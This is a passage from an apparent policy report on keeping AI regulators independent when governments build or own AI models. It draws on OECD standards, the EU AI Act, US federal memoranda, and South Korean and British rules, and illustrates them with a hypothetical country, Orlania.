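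Less formal pressure is harder to count. Twelve regulators received statements of the government's expectations, and eight of them considered the statements binding or influential. Only four regulators mentioned informal contact as a way ministers made their preferences known. The OECD thinks such contact could be the strongest form of pressure because outsiders cannot see it, and for the same reason the true number may be higher than four.

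A regulator can sometimes resist a minister by disagreeing publicly. In 2011 France's energy minister announced that households would get free smart electricity meters, although the energy regulator had the sole power to decide how to cover the cost. The regulator's chairman publicly corrected the minister. An AI regulator could similarly correct a minister who announced that a national model was safe before the tests were complete, but only if the regulator's head could speak without the minister's approval.

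Appointments give governments a less visible way to influence decisions. The executive appointed the heads of 29 regulators, and parliament appointed those of seven. Eight regulators used a selection committee or an outside panel to find candidates. A few reported that the government chose its nominees "behind closed doors". The OECD considers nomination more critical than the formal appointment, which is usually more open.

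About half of the regulators restricted the jobs board members could take after leaving. These rules usually keep a former member out of the regulated industry for a year or two but allow a return to government service. That makes sense if the industry is private. But if the government builds AI, its ministries are regulated too, and a board member who hopes to return to one has much the same conflict as one who hopes for a job at an AI company. A rule like Japan's, which limits nuclear regulators' return to ministries that promote nuclear power, would suit an AI regulator better.

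The OECD's summary of the study reports that 88% of the regulators received their budgets one year at a time, which gives politicians an annual opportunity to punish an unwelcome decision. That figure seems to cover only some of the 48 regulators. A chart in the study shows 16 with annual budgets and two with longer ones, or about 89% with annual budgets, while 23 were funded by fees and other charges. Annual budgets are therefore a common weakness among regulators that rely on taxes, but the study doesn't show that 88% of all regulators have them.

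Funding a regulator through fees is not necessarily safer. In Latvia, the cabinet sets the fee that regulated companies pay for the utilities regulator, within a legal limit, and ministries have controlling stakes in some of those companies. During the global financial crisis, the cabinet cut the fee from 0.2% to 0.17% of revenue, which would have reduced the regulator's income by 15% even if the companies' revenue had not fallen. Many governments were cutting budgets at the time, so ownership may have had nothing to do with the decision. But the cut saved money for companies the ministries controlled and left their regulator with less.

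A fee based on sales also works badly when the regulated party is a ministry. A 0.2% levy on a company with sales of €500 million raises €1 million. The same levy on a model that a ministry gives to hospitals for free raises nothing, although the model may take inspectors just as long to test. Either private developers or the government whose model is being tested then has to pay for those tests.

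### A culture of independence

The OECD concluded from the survey that formal rules have to shape how staff and leaders work every day. It accepts that a regulator inside a ministry can be more independent in practice than one that is a separate body. Its 2017 guidance, *Creating a Culture of Independence*, covers role clarity, transparency and accountability, financial independence, the independence of leaders, and staff behaviour.

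The reasoning behind this is that leaders face most of the pressure but depend on their staff for technical advice. A director who wants to get round an unwelcome test result has to overrule the engineers in writing if they feel free to record it, but not if they have learned to soften their findings. In the 2016 survey, 26 regulators had a code of ethics, but only two had an outside ombudsman overseeing it. Outsiders find it hard to judge whether staff take such a code seriously, as the international reviewers of Japan's nuclear regulator discovered.

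Later OECD figures, which again count legal independence, show that 84% of electronic communications regulators in member countries are independent in law, as are 83% of rail regulators and 76% of water regulators, compared with 50% for air transport. The OECD adds that EU directives drove the creation of independent energy and rail regulators in EU countries. Some governments therefore granted independence because EU law required it, and no comparable law requires most governments to have an independent AI regulator.

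Nobody knows which protections matter most. The OECD's review of earlier research found that most studies treat independence as a yes-or-no question and few isolate the effect of any single feature. One study it cites found that countries with larger dominant telephone companies tended to have more independent regulators, and suggested that the companies might find a regulator easier to win over once it was independent of the government. This is a reason for caution with AI, because a regulator independent of ministers would still face a few large developers that know far more than it does.

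### Separating ownership from regulation

The 2021 Recommendation on Competitive Neutrality deals with fairness between companies. The OECD (2015) had already defined the principle broadly, so that a government's "contact, ownership or involvement" in the market should not give any company an undue advantage, in law or in fact. The OECD's *Competitive Neutrality Toolkit*, which advises on applying the Recommendation, distinguishes rules whose content favours some companies from rules that look the same for everyone but exempt some companies from particular provisions. An inspector of AI systems who overlooked a fault in a state-backed model would create an unofficial exemption.

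The OECD also expects competition authorities to treat public and private companies alike, but it admits that government bodies in some countries are reluctant to answer investigators' requests for information. It allows special rules for state-owned companies if the rules are meant to restore fair competition. A government could use this exception to make its own AI company publish safety results that private developers are allowed to keep secret, which would help address suspicions of favouritism.

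Private developers could complain to a competition authority if an AI regulator favoured the state's model. The OECD reports that some authorities can directly remove a government measure that distorts competition, while others have to challenge it in court. Neither kind of authority can judge whether a model is safe.

The most detailed standard is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024). It warns that a state which makes policy, regulates a market and owns companies in it becomes "at the same time a major market player and an arbitrator". It calls for clearly separating the officials who exercise ownership from those who regulate the market or make policy for it. The OECD calls this separation "a fundamental prerequisite" for fair competition, and asks governments to consider perceived as well as actual conflicts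 of interest. It does not object to coordination between the two groups.

Government bodies that buy from a state-owned company, or are its main suppliers, should also be separate from the body that manages its shares. The state should not exempt the company's economic activities from laws or their enforcement. Competitors should be able to sue the company, or the state as its owner, without fear of government retaliation.

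### A ministry, a majority owner and a 5% stake

How much of this applies depends mostly on the legal form of the state's involvement.

| Arrangement | 2014 regulator principles | 2021 competitive neutrality | 2024 state-owned enterprise guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ministry trains a model | Apply | Probably apply only if the model competes with private suppliers | Generally do not apply |
| The state owns most of a developer | Apply | Apply | Apply, with lighter duties for a pure public service |
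| The state passively holds 5% of a developer | Apply | Apply | Do not apply unless other rights give the state control |

**The majority-owned developer** is the case the OECD had in mind. Suppose Orlania's state investment fund had raised its stake in the language-model company from a fifth to 60%, and the company, rather than the digital ministry, had built the larger model. Neither the digital ministry nor the health service, which buys from the company, could then manage the shares. The fund could manage them under the finance minister, for example. Ministers able to influence the company's operating conditions could not sit on its board, and civil servants on the board could not take part in regulatory decisions about the company.

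The company would also have to pay a fair price for its inputs. The OECD specifically includes access to data, so public medical records would have to be available to the company's competitors on the same terms. The same would apply to time on the public supercomputer. These are strong protections against hidden subsidies, which AI safety inspectors would not normally look for.

The OECD requires states to separate ownership from regulation but does not specify whether the owner and the regulator may work for the same minister. Norway's oil regulator and the state's oil shares were under one minister for decades. Two offices with different staff might satisfy the wording, but a minister who supervised both would still have the conflict the rule is supposed to prevent, so the better reading is that they should answer to different ministers.

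The other uncertainty is whether the company would count as a pure public service provider. A state-owned company whose sole activity is supplying a public service the market would not provide has to follow only the relevant parts of the guidelines, particularly those on governance, sustainability, integrity and transparency. Orlania could argue that its company belongs in this category because no private company would build a good Orlanian model. The argument would weaken once the company sold the model to businesses that could buy a foreign one.

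The OECD's 2024 guidelines largely do not apply to a ministry that trains its own AI model. They cover undertakings that national law recognises as enterprises, and the OECD generally does not apply them to bodies that carry out a normal function of government. A ministry is not an enterprise, and it may offer its model free or at cost, which the OECD generally does not regard as an economic activity. If Orlania moved the model into a public corporation that sold access to it, the guidelines would probably apply, even though the model and its risks would be the same.

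So the standard on ownership is weakest where the state is closest to the AI system, and Orlania's government would have to look to the principles for regulators instead. Those principles are clear that the digital ministry should not both train the model and inspect it, and that the inspectors should be at arm's length from politics, since the same law covers private developers. But the principles would not require the ministry to publish what the model cost or to offer private developers the same records.

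Whether the OECD's standards cover the passive 5% stake depends on whether it gives the state control. Under the OECD's definition, the state controls a company if it holds most of the voting rights or has an equivalent degree of influence, such as the power to appoint the chief executive or most of the board, or a veto over decisive matters. Whether a "golden share" is enough depends on the powers it carries. A minority holding can also count if a shareholders' agreement gives the state effective control.

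Several small state holdings can together make a company state-owned under the OECD's definition. If the treasury held 5% of a developer's votes, a state bank 18% and a sovereign fund 30%, and the three acted together, they would have 53% and the company would be state-owned. If the state held only the treasury's 5%, with no board seat or veto, the company would not be state-owned. Under the stake's published terms, the US government's 9.9% of Intel would also fall outside the definition, because the government must vote with Intel's board on most matters.

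Regulatory power does not change this answer, because the OECD does not normally count influence a state exerts through "bona fide regulation" as control. Suppose a government held 5% of a company and also approved every customer for its newest model, as US officials did for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 without owning any shares. The government would have enormous influence over the company's business, but the company would probably remain outside the guidelines as long as the approvals were a genuine safety measure. The government's conflict of interest would make that hard to judge.

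The definition therefore excludes a case in which the state is both shareholder and regulator. The OECD also asks governments to publish a yearly report on all their state-owned enterprises. Under this definition, a government with small stakes in 40 companies and control of none would have no companies to include.

There are reasons to draw the line at control. Many states hold small stakes in thousands of listed companies through pension funds, and it would be pointless to treat each one as a state-owned enterprise. A minority owner also can't order a company to ignore a safety rule. But the danger of a 5% stake is that the regulator may favour the company, which it can do even if the state doesn't control it.

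Competitive neutrality fills part of this gap, because the 2015 definition covers any government ownership or involvement that gives a company an undue advantage. Lenient enforcement for a company in which the state held 5% would breach the principle. But the principle would not require the government to move the shares to another department beforehand, so a competitor would have to show that the leniency had happened.

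### What the standards cannot do

The OECD describes its guidelines as non-binding and aspirational, and leaves governments to decide how to achieve the outcomes it recommends. Countries that adhere to the guidelines promise only to "take due account" of them, and the OECD acknowledges that compliance still "varies considerably". Its committee on corporate governance will report on progress five years after the 2024 revision. Nobody can fine a government or take it to court for ignoring the guidelines, whereas the European Commission could take Germany to court over Deutsche Telekom because EU law bound it. India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which all fund or own AI developers, are not OECD members, and the OECD can only invite countries that have not adhered to take account of the guidelines.

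The evidence behind the regulator principles also comes from a narrow set of industries. About 70% of the regulators in the 2016 survey supervised a single sector, mostly energy, communications or transport. The OECD argues, plausibly, that any regulator can face improper influence. But these regulators mainly set prices and access terms for networks that change slowly, and even among them, 14 of the 39 that answered had difficulty finding competent staff. The survey also relied on the regulators' own answers, and they had some reason to describe themselves as independent.

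The reasons for independence differ too. The OECD's literature review traces independent regulators largely to industries that needed long-term private investment, and a ministry that pays for its own model doesn't need private investors. It has citizens to protect, but they did not choose to invest in the model and can't threaten to withdraw their money.

A more basic limit of competitive neutrality is that it does not ensure safety. A regulator that lets every developer, public or private, release models with dangerous faults treats them all equally and so satisfies the principle. A state that wants its whole AI industry to grow could meet the standard in this way.

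## How do AI laws treat the state's own systems?

A law can require a government to hold its own AI to the same rules as everyone else's, whereas the OECD can only advise it to. The main AI laws cover most public bodies, but they often let these bodies do more of their own checking than companies and limit the penalties they face. Four questions show how firmly each law binds the state.

| Rules | Do they cover the state's own systems? | Who supervises them? | Can the supervisor punish a public body? | Who can grant exceptions? |
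|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for national governments | Yes, except for purely military, defence or national security uses | A national authority or the Commission's AI Office | It can stop a system, but each country decides on fines | The supervising authority |
| EU AI Act, for EU institutions | Yes, with the same exception | The European Data Protection Supervisor | Yes, with low maximum fines | The same supervisor |
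| US federal memoranda | Yes, except for national security systems | Each agency, overseen by the White House budget office | They provide for no fines | The agency's own chief AI officer |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes, if the public body develops AI or offers services based on it, except for defence and security | The science ministry | Yes, with very small fines | The government, by decree |
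| United Kingdom, with no general AI law | Only through general laws, such as data protection | Several regulators and the courts | Yes, but the data protection regulator has reduced its fines | Ministers, on national security grounds |

### National governments under the European AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates "providers", which develop AI systems and sell them or put them into service, and "deployers", which use them. Both definitions include public authorities. If Orlania belonged to the EU, its digital ministry would be a provider and its health service a deployer.

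Public bodies that deploy AI have some duties that most companies do not. Before using most high-risk systems, such as one that decides who receives a benefit, a public body must assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights. It must also register its use of the system in an EU database. The public can read most of that database, but not the entries from police, border and asylum authorities.

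Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether an army or a contractor runs them. A system built for an intelligence service therefore comes under the Act if the police start using it to investigate ordinary crime. The EU's Court of Justice has held, in cases about telephone records, that a government cannot avoid EU law merely by invoking national security. So a court could reject a false national security claim, but only if someone outside the government knew enough about the system to bring a case.

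Article 70 requires national AI authorities to work "independently, impartially and without bias". It does not ban instructions from ministers, fix terms of office or stop the authority from being part of a ministry that builds AI. EU telecoms law is stricter because it requires structural separation between regulating a company and owning it. Under Article 70, Orlania could leave its inspectors inside the digital ministry and argue that they decided each case impartially, and critics would have to prove otherwise.

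The Act gives stronger protection to the supervisors of high-risk AI in policing, border control, justice and elections. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, an online edition of the amended text, countries must assign these systems to their data protection authority or to another body that meets the same conditions, which are set out in a 2016 directive on police data. The authority's members serve at least four years, take no instructions, and can lose their posts only for serious misconduct or because they no longer qualify. The authority also chooses its own staff and has a separate public budget. It may not interfere with judges' work on cases.

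Systems that decide on benefits, school places or jobs are not on this list, although they can do serious harm and a ministry may well have built them. A system that wrongly rejects a disability claim can therefore have a less independent supervisor than a system that scans faces at a border. For example, a German bill drafted in 2025 gave most supervision to the Federal Network Agency, the telecoms and energy regulator, but created an independent chamber within it for police, border and court systems.

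A supervising authority can allow a high-risk system into use before it has passed the required checks, for exceptional reasons such as public security or protecting life. In an emergency, the police may start using a system before asking permission, but if the authority refuses, they must stop and discard the results.

### Who inspects a model that a ministry trained?

The EU's amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves the military exclusion, the independence duty and the special supervisors for policing unchanged, but it changes who inspects a government that trains its own model.

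The Commission's AI Office already supervised general-purpose models. It is now also the only supervisor of most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. Suppose Orlania's digital ministry used its national model to build a system for assessing benefit claims. Officials in Brussels, who do not work for any Orlanian minister, would supervise that system instead of the ministry's own inspectors. This is an improvement, similar to the outside enforcement that the Commission and the Court provided against Germany over Deutsche Telekom.

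However, the exceptions are wide. National authorities still supervise medical devices and other products under EU safety law, critical infrastructure such as power grids, systems that police and border authorities provide, and AI for the courts. They also supervise most bodies that only use a system. If Orlania's hospital assistant counted as a medical device, an Orlanian regulator would still supervise it.

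When the AI Office needs access to a public authority's data or AI system, the national authority must assist it. Local officials know the language and the law, but in Orlania they might be the digital ministry's own inspectors. The AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches and fines and name the parties, so a ministry could not easily hide a finding against it.

The Commission, which also funds model projects, has its own conflict of interest. The amendments confirm that the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees AI systems that EU institutions build or use, but they make no similar exception for general-purpose models. If the Commission trained and released such a model, its own AI Office would regulate it.

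The high-risk rules do not yet apply to a ministry's benefits system. The amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company whose system is already in use by the relevant date need not comply unless it significantly changes the design. For existing systems intended for public authorities, providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If Orlania launched its benefits system in November 2027, it could run the system for 32 months after the rules took effect without meeting them.

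### Fines that return to the same budget

The Act's maximum fines differ greatly depending on who breaks it. The law firm CMS gives the limits that Article 100 sets for EU institutions.

| Breach | Company | EU institution | National public body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €1.5 million | Each country decides |
| Breaking most other rules | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €750,000 | Each country decides |

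A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €700 million for a prohibited practice, 467 times the €1.5 million maximum for an EU institution. Frontex, the EU's border agency, has an annual budget of more than €900 million, so the €750,000 limit for other violations is less than 0.1% of its budget.

Limiting fines on public bodies makes some sense, because fines on EU institutions go into the EU's general budget, which pays for most of those institutions. Article 100 of the EU AI Act also forbids fines that would stop an institution from working properly. An order to stop using a system would affect a public body more than a fine, and the supervisor can give one whether or not it can impose fines.

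Article 99 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires each country to set rules on how far its own public bodies can be fined. EU data protection law has long given governments the same choice. Germany exempted most public bodies from fines, and Ireland capped fines at €1 million for public bodies that do not compete with companies.

The 2026 amendments leave unclear whether the AI Office can fine ministries in a country that has banned such fines. They let the AI Office impose the fines in paragraphs 3 to 7 of Article 99, but public bodies are covered in paragraph 8. The country could argue that its ban also binds the AI Office, while the AI Office could reply that the amendments set no such limit on it. The separate power to fine developers of general-purpose models has no exemption for public bodies, so a ministry could in theory be fined up to €15 million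 for its model.

### The supervisor of the EU's own institutions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) has strong formal independence. The European Parliament and the governments of the member states appoint the supervisor for five years, and only the Court of Justice can order a dismissal. In *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, a speech to members of the European Parliament, Wiewiórowski (2026) described the office's roles. It supervises the AI that EU institutions use, certifies some of their biometric systems before use, and still enforces data protection. It also uses AI, so it must follow the rules it enforces.

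The office put its AI supervisors in a separate unit from its data protection staff and hired some of them with budgetary help from Parliament. But it still supervises its own use of AI, and a unit that certified a biometric system might be reluctant to find fault with it later. Wiewiórowski did not claim to have solved all these problems, and mentioned possible new internal rules for cooperation between the AI and data protection roles.

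He called the early enforcement a "soft approach". Before the bans on certain AI practices took effect in February 2025, the office asked the institutions in writing to check their own systems, stop anything prohibited and report back. They reported no prohibited practices. That may be true, but they judged themselves, and an institution that had misread the law would have given the same answer.

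The office also asked institutions to volunteer information about their high-risk systems. The largest groups of reported systems were in employment and in security, justice and migration. The supervisor's staff have since visited Frontex and Europol, the EU's police agency. Voluntary reporting is a sensible way for a small office to learn what systems exist, but agencies are most likely to leave out the ones they least want to discuss.

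### American agencies assess themselves

In the United States, two April 2025 memoranda from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the main AI rules for federal agencies. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy* explains that M-25-21 applies to departments, government corporations (which include the Tennessee Valley Authority) and independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission. The memo exempts national security systems, which have their own policies.

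Each US federal agency decides which of its AI systems are "high-impact", meaning that people's rights or safety depend heavily on their output. Those systems must meet minimum requirements, including testing before use and human oversight. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* adds that people affected by an AI-enabled decision must be able to appeal, and that an agency must stop using a system that does not comply. On paper, these requirements go beyond what federal law requires of most private companies that use AI.

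An agency's own chief AI officer can waive any of the minimum requirements, without approval from anyone outside the agency, after finding that meeting the requirement would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct important work. The agency has to publish its waivers and report them to OMB, according to a law firm's summary, *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. Publication is a valuable check because journalists and members of Congress can ask why an agency skipped tests of a benefits system.

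The chief AI officers who grant waivers are also supposed to promote AI. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that they must both ensure compliance and champion their agency's AI strategy. A Trump White House fact sheet, which MeriTalk quotes, redefined them as "change agents and AI advocates", but the Biden administration had also wanted them to champion AI. Holmström and Milgrom's theory suggests that compliance will suffer because it is harder to measure than promotion.

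OMB can pressure an agency that ignores the memoranda, especially through the agency's budget, but OMB works for a president who wants agencies to adopt AI faster. The president can also withdraw the memoranda without Congress's approval.

### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, so the agencies it criticises do not control its budget or its findings. It can recommend changes but cannot order them. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), GAO counted 94 AI-related requirements in federal laws, executive orders and guidance.

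One of the simplest duties is to publish a yearly list of AI systems. Congress wrote this duty into law in 2022, after a presidential order had required such lists. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* (2026) reports that the Small Business Administration, which supports small companies with loans and advice, published no list for any year from 2021 to 2024. Its first list, published in March 2026, contained seven uses, which officials described as far from full implementation. The agency may therefore have had very little to disclose before then, though nobody outside it could have known that at the time.

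The problem was wider in earlier years. Biometric Update's *US agencies not complying with AI laws and rules*, an account of a 2023 GAO audit, reports that 15 agencies needed to correct their lists of AI projects and 12 had not met AI governance requirements. Some of the listed projects did not involve AI. GAO partly blamed the lack of a common federal definition of AI, a fairer explanation than concealment.

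These failures resemble the monitoring violations in the drinking-water studies. But private companies have no duty to publish such lists, so the audits cannot show whether government does worse. They also provide little evidence of whether the AI systems themselves were safe.

Agencies' use of AI is growing quickly, which is concerning given this record. At 11 agencies, the number of reported uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). Better reporting may explain part of the increase.

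### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its duties apply to "AI business operators", which include both companies and state agencies that develop AI or offer products or services that use it. The Act's list of high-impact uses includes public bodies' decisions about who qualifies for a public service. An agency that only uses a purchased tool for its own office work probably has no duties as an operator, though this is less clear when that work leads to decisions about citizens.

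South Korea's science ministry enforces the Act and also pays for the country's national model programme. An operator unsure whether its system is high-impact can ask the ministry to decide, so a team building a state-funded model could be asking its own funder. The ministry can demand documents, investigate, and order an operator to stop or correct a breach. The highest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

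The Act does not apply to AI developed and used only for national defence or security, and a presidential decree sets the details. Operators of high-impact AI only have to make an effort to assess its effects on fundamental rights. When public bodies buy high-impact AI, they must give priority to products that have had such an assessment. This gives private suppliers a commercial reason to assess their products, which a ministry building its own system would not have.

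### The United Kingdom and the American states

Britain has no general AI statute, so its public bodies answer to older laws on data protection, equality and human rights, which can be effective. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. One man, whom the cameras had probably scanned, brought the case, which fits Koppell's finding that courts were more active in cases about public bodies.

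The Information Commissioner's Office can fine public bodies for misusing personal data, but since 2022 it has reduced those fines, reasoning that they take money from public services. In 2024 it fined the Police Service of Northern Ireland £750,000 for publishing its staff's details by mistake, and said the fine would otherwise have been £5.6 million. A minister can also sign a certificate that exempts personal data from much of the data protection law on national security grounds.

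The British government also requires its departments to publish records of the algorithmic tools they use in decisions that affect the public. A parliamentary committee found only 33 records on the official website in January 2025. British departments were therefore as slow to publish as some American agencies, but they did not break a law because the requirement is a policy rather than a statute.

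American state laws have little effect on public developers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies its heaviest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which a public laboratory that sells nothing would never reach. Since January 2026, Texas has barred its state agencies from using AI to give people social scores and required them to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. But the Texas law's definition of a government body excludes public universities, which are the most likely public developers. The attorney general, who enforces the law, also normally represents state agencies in court.

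No U.S. state can regulate a federal laboratory's model unless Congress agrees. The same principle once exempted the Tennessee Valley Authority's power plants from state pollution permits.

### What disappears when the state is both developer and user

When a government buys AI from a company, the two sides check each other. Under the EU Act, the provider of a high-risk system must give the deployer instructions describing its accuracy and known risks, and the deployer must report serious incidents to the provider. The deployer can refuse to pay or choose another supplier. If one ministry is both provider and deployer, it writes the instructions for itself and reports incidents to itself. US rules on buying AI and South Korea's preference for assessed products have no effect in this case, because the ministry is not buying the system.

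Penalties are also weaker, because fines set as a percentage of turnover have no effect on a body that sells nothing. If the ministry classifies the system as serving only national security, most of the remaining duties no longer apply.

The remaining duties are mostly ones the ministry performs itself. It must test the system, keep records, assess the effect on people's rights, add the system to a public list and, in the United States, offer people a way to appeal. These duties can be demanding, and the public lists give outsiders a place to start looking into a system. But most of the duties leave the first judgement to the officials who want the system to launch. In Orlania, those officials would write the risk assessment, decide whether the hospital fault was serious enough to record, and receive the hospitals' complaints about it.

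## What would protect an AI regulator from a government that owns AI?

Most safeguards for regulators are designed to protect them from companies. Metzger (2011) observed in *Designing Agency Independence* that the right design depends on what the agency should be independent from, and Orlania's inspectors need protection from their own government. The American law professor Rachel Barkow gives the fullest list of safeguards in *Insulating Agencies* (2010). She wrote about fields such as consumer protection, where a rich industry puts pressure on the regulator and hardly anyone is organised on the other side. She thought lawyers had worried too much about whether a president can dismiss an agency's head, and too little about the agency's funding, its hiring rules and other agencies' powers over it. Some of her safeguards also work against a government that owns AI, but others are much weaker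 there.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate unit in the same ministry | The people who built the model also test it | Very little | The minister leans on both units |
| Separate agency | The chief inspector has to please the ministry | Duplicate staff | Cut its budget or appoint a friendly head |
| Separate minister | One minister answers for both the launch and the inspection | Slower decisions | The cabinet settles the matter in private |
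| Body answering to the legislature | The whole cabinet wants the launch | Often no power to enforce | A loyal majority in parliament |
| Multi-year or formula funding | Budget cuts follow unwelcome decisions | Less control over spending | Change the formula, or leave the money unclaimed |
| Fixed terms and limits on later jobs | Regulators fear dismissal or hope for a post | Fewer good applicants | Appoint loyalists to begin with |
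| Own testers and computers | The regulator depends on the ministry's account of its model | Scarce engineers and expensive chips | Hand over a different version of the model |
| Shares in an arm's-length fund | The same officials manage the shares and regulate the company | The state gives up influence over the company | Pressure from a minister above both |
| Published test results | Nobody outside can see leniency | Details may help attackers | Generous thresholds and late summaries |
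| Audit offices and courts | Nobody reviews the regulator's decisions | Slow | Secrecy |
| Licensed private regulators | Government has too few experts | Fees, and a new industry to supervise | Choose the easiest firm |
| Inspection by other states | Every domestic body belongs to the same state | Foreigners learn the model's weaknesses | Refuse entry |

### Where the regulator sits

A separate unit inside Orlania's digital ministry, with its own manager, would stop the engineers from assessing their own work. Britain's AI testers have roughly this arrangement, which protects them from their colleagues but not from the minister.

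Barkow warns that a separate agency's own head, staff and legal powers achieve nothing if a body that answers to the president can veto the agency's decisions. Even a duty to consult can weaken an agency, because it gives opponents early notice and time to organise. If Orlania's law made the new agency consult the digital ministry before blocking a model, the ministry could use the time to lobby the cabinet. A better law would make the ministry notify the agency before each launch.

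Many governments put several people in charge of an agency instead of one. Barkow favours commissions with members from more than one party, partly because a member who disagrees can publish a dissent, which she compares to a fire alarm that alerts Congress and the public. This would suit an AI regulator well, since a dissenting member could reveal that the majority had been lenient with the national model. But presidents who take over from the other party have usually gained a majority for their own party on American commissions within about 14 months, and more recently within about 20 months. Since the Supreme Court's ruling in June 2026, a president can probably also dismiss the dissenters.

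Moving the agency to a different minister, as Japan did with nuclear safety, puts it under someone who isn't responsible for launching the AI system. But both ministers still sit in the same cabinet, and cabinets usually argue in private. A body that answers to the legislature is independent of the cabinet. Britain's auditor general, for example, serves a single ten-year term, and the king can dismiss the holder only if both houses of Parliament ask him to. Few legislatures, however, give such a body the power to stop anything. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so a testing body under Congress's control could not block a launch.

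### Money, people and machines

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission can send its budget request directly to Congress without the White House editing it first, but according to Barkow, it still went decades without a budget increase. She thinks an agency is safer with its own income, such as compulsory fees, but her main example shows a danger of relying on fees. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks could choose between regulators, and two federal agencies funded by bank fees competed for them. Both used their powers to override state laws that protected borrowers.

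Formula funding, in which the law fixes the amount for years ahead, is the usual alternative for a regulator whose government owns AI. Congress gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, created in 2010, a share of the Federal Reserve's money up to a fixed cap. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, who also ran the White House budget office, announced that it would not take its next instalment. Congress then cut the cap by nearly half. A funding formula protects an agency only while its head wants the money and the legislature does not change the law. Alaska has had a legal formula for its dividend to residents for four decades, but Modern Diplomacy reports that politicians have withheld billions of dollars due under it since 2016.

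Fixed terms protect a regulator who is willing to annoy the government, but governments try not to appoint such people. Barkow points out that presidents now vet candidates so carefully that they rarely need to dismiss anyone. She suggests requiring professional qualifications, which leaves presidents fewer loyalists to choose from. Presidents look for scientific expertise when they choose heads of the Food and Drug Administration, and those heads have often defended drug regulation whatever the president thought. A law could require most of an AI regulator's board to have tested or built large models. But Orlania might have only a few dozen such people, most of whom had worked for the digital ministry.

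Limits on the jobs regulators can take after leaving office can also reduce the temptation to favor future employers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, failed to act against widespread mutual fund trading abuses until New York's attorney general sued. Barkow reports that, according to experts, its officials preferred not to upset firms they might soon work for. Limits much longer than the usual year or two would deter applicants, and Barkow suggests higher pay to make up for them. That would be expensive in AI, where leading laboratories pay far more than governments. As in Japan, the limits should also cover jobs in the ministries that promote or build the technology, because a government can offer those jobs quietly.

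A regulator also needs its own engineers and enough computing power to run the model without the ministry's help. If the ministry runs the tests and reports the results, the regulator can only check what the ministry chose to include. The Senate committee that designed the American nuclear regulator in 1974 gave it research staff for this reason. The ministry might still submit one version of the model and launch another. The regulator can detect this by comparing the hash of the model it tested with the hash of the model in use. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. Each update would then need at least a quick test, which would frustrate a ministry that wants to fix small faults every day.

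### Too few experts to divide?

The objection to all this is practical. Suppose Orlania has 12 people who can test a large model properly. Working together in the ministry, they have an 80% chance of finding a serious fault. If they find one, they have only a 40% chance of getting anyone to fix it, so the chance that they find the fault and someone fixes it is 0.8 × 0.4 = 32%.

If four of them moved to a separate agency, they might find the fault only half the time but act on it in nine cases out of ten. The chance that the fault is both found and acted on would then rise to 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%. If they found only 30% of such faults, it would fall to 27%, and the ministry's larger team would do better. On these invented figures, the agency alone does better than the undivided team only if it finds more than about 36% of serious faults.

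But the other eight are still working. If they find 70% of serious faults and the ministry still acts on 40% of those, they catch 28% on their own. A fault then reaches the public only if it gets past both teams. Even with the weaker agency, that happens 0.72 × 0.73 = 53% of the time, compared with 68% when everyone worked in the ministry. Splitting the staff between two bodies can therefore catch more faults than keeping them all in one.

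This result assumes that the teams' successes are unrelated. Two teams that use the same standard tests will find the same easy faults and miss the same hard ones, so most of the benefit disappears. Barkow also warns that agencies sharing a duty may each leave the work to the other. She would make one of them mainly responsible. In Orlania that should be the agency, with the ministry still obliged to run and record its own tests.

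### Keeping the shares away from the rules

When the state owns part of a private developer, the government can transfer its shares to an arm's-length fund instead of changing the regulator. The fund would have its own managers, the law would forbid ministers to instruct it, and the shares would carry no votes. This separates the officials who get credit when the share price rises from those who write the rules.

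After the 2008 banking crisis, Britain separated its ownership of rescued banks from their supervision. A Treasury-owned company, UK Financial Investments, managed the state's shares, and a separate regulator supervised the banks. In 2013 that regulator fined the Royal Bank of Scotland £87.5 million for manipulating benchmark interest rates, although the state owned about four-fifths of the bank. American authorities were punishing the bank for the same conduct, so leniency by the British regulator would have been conspicuous. The case shows that a government can fine a company it owns, but it is weaker evidence of what a government would do without foreign scrutiny.

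Non-voting shares have a drawback for people who want public ownership to give the public influence over AI, because a state without votes or board seats cannot push for more safety testing from inside the company. The state also keeps its financial interest. Dividends still go to the public budget, and a finance minister who relies on them may complain about a strict rule.

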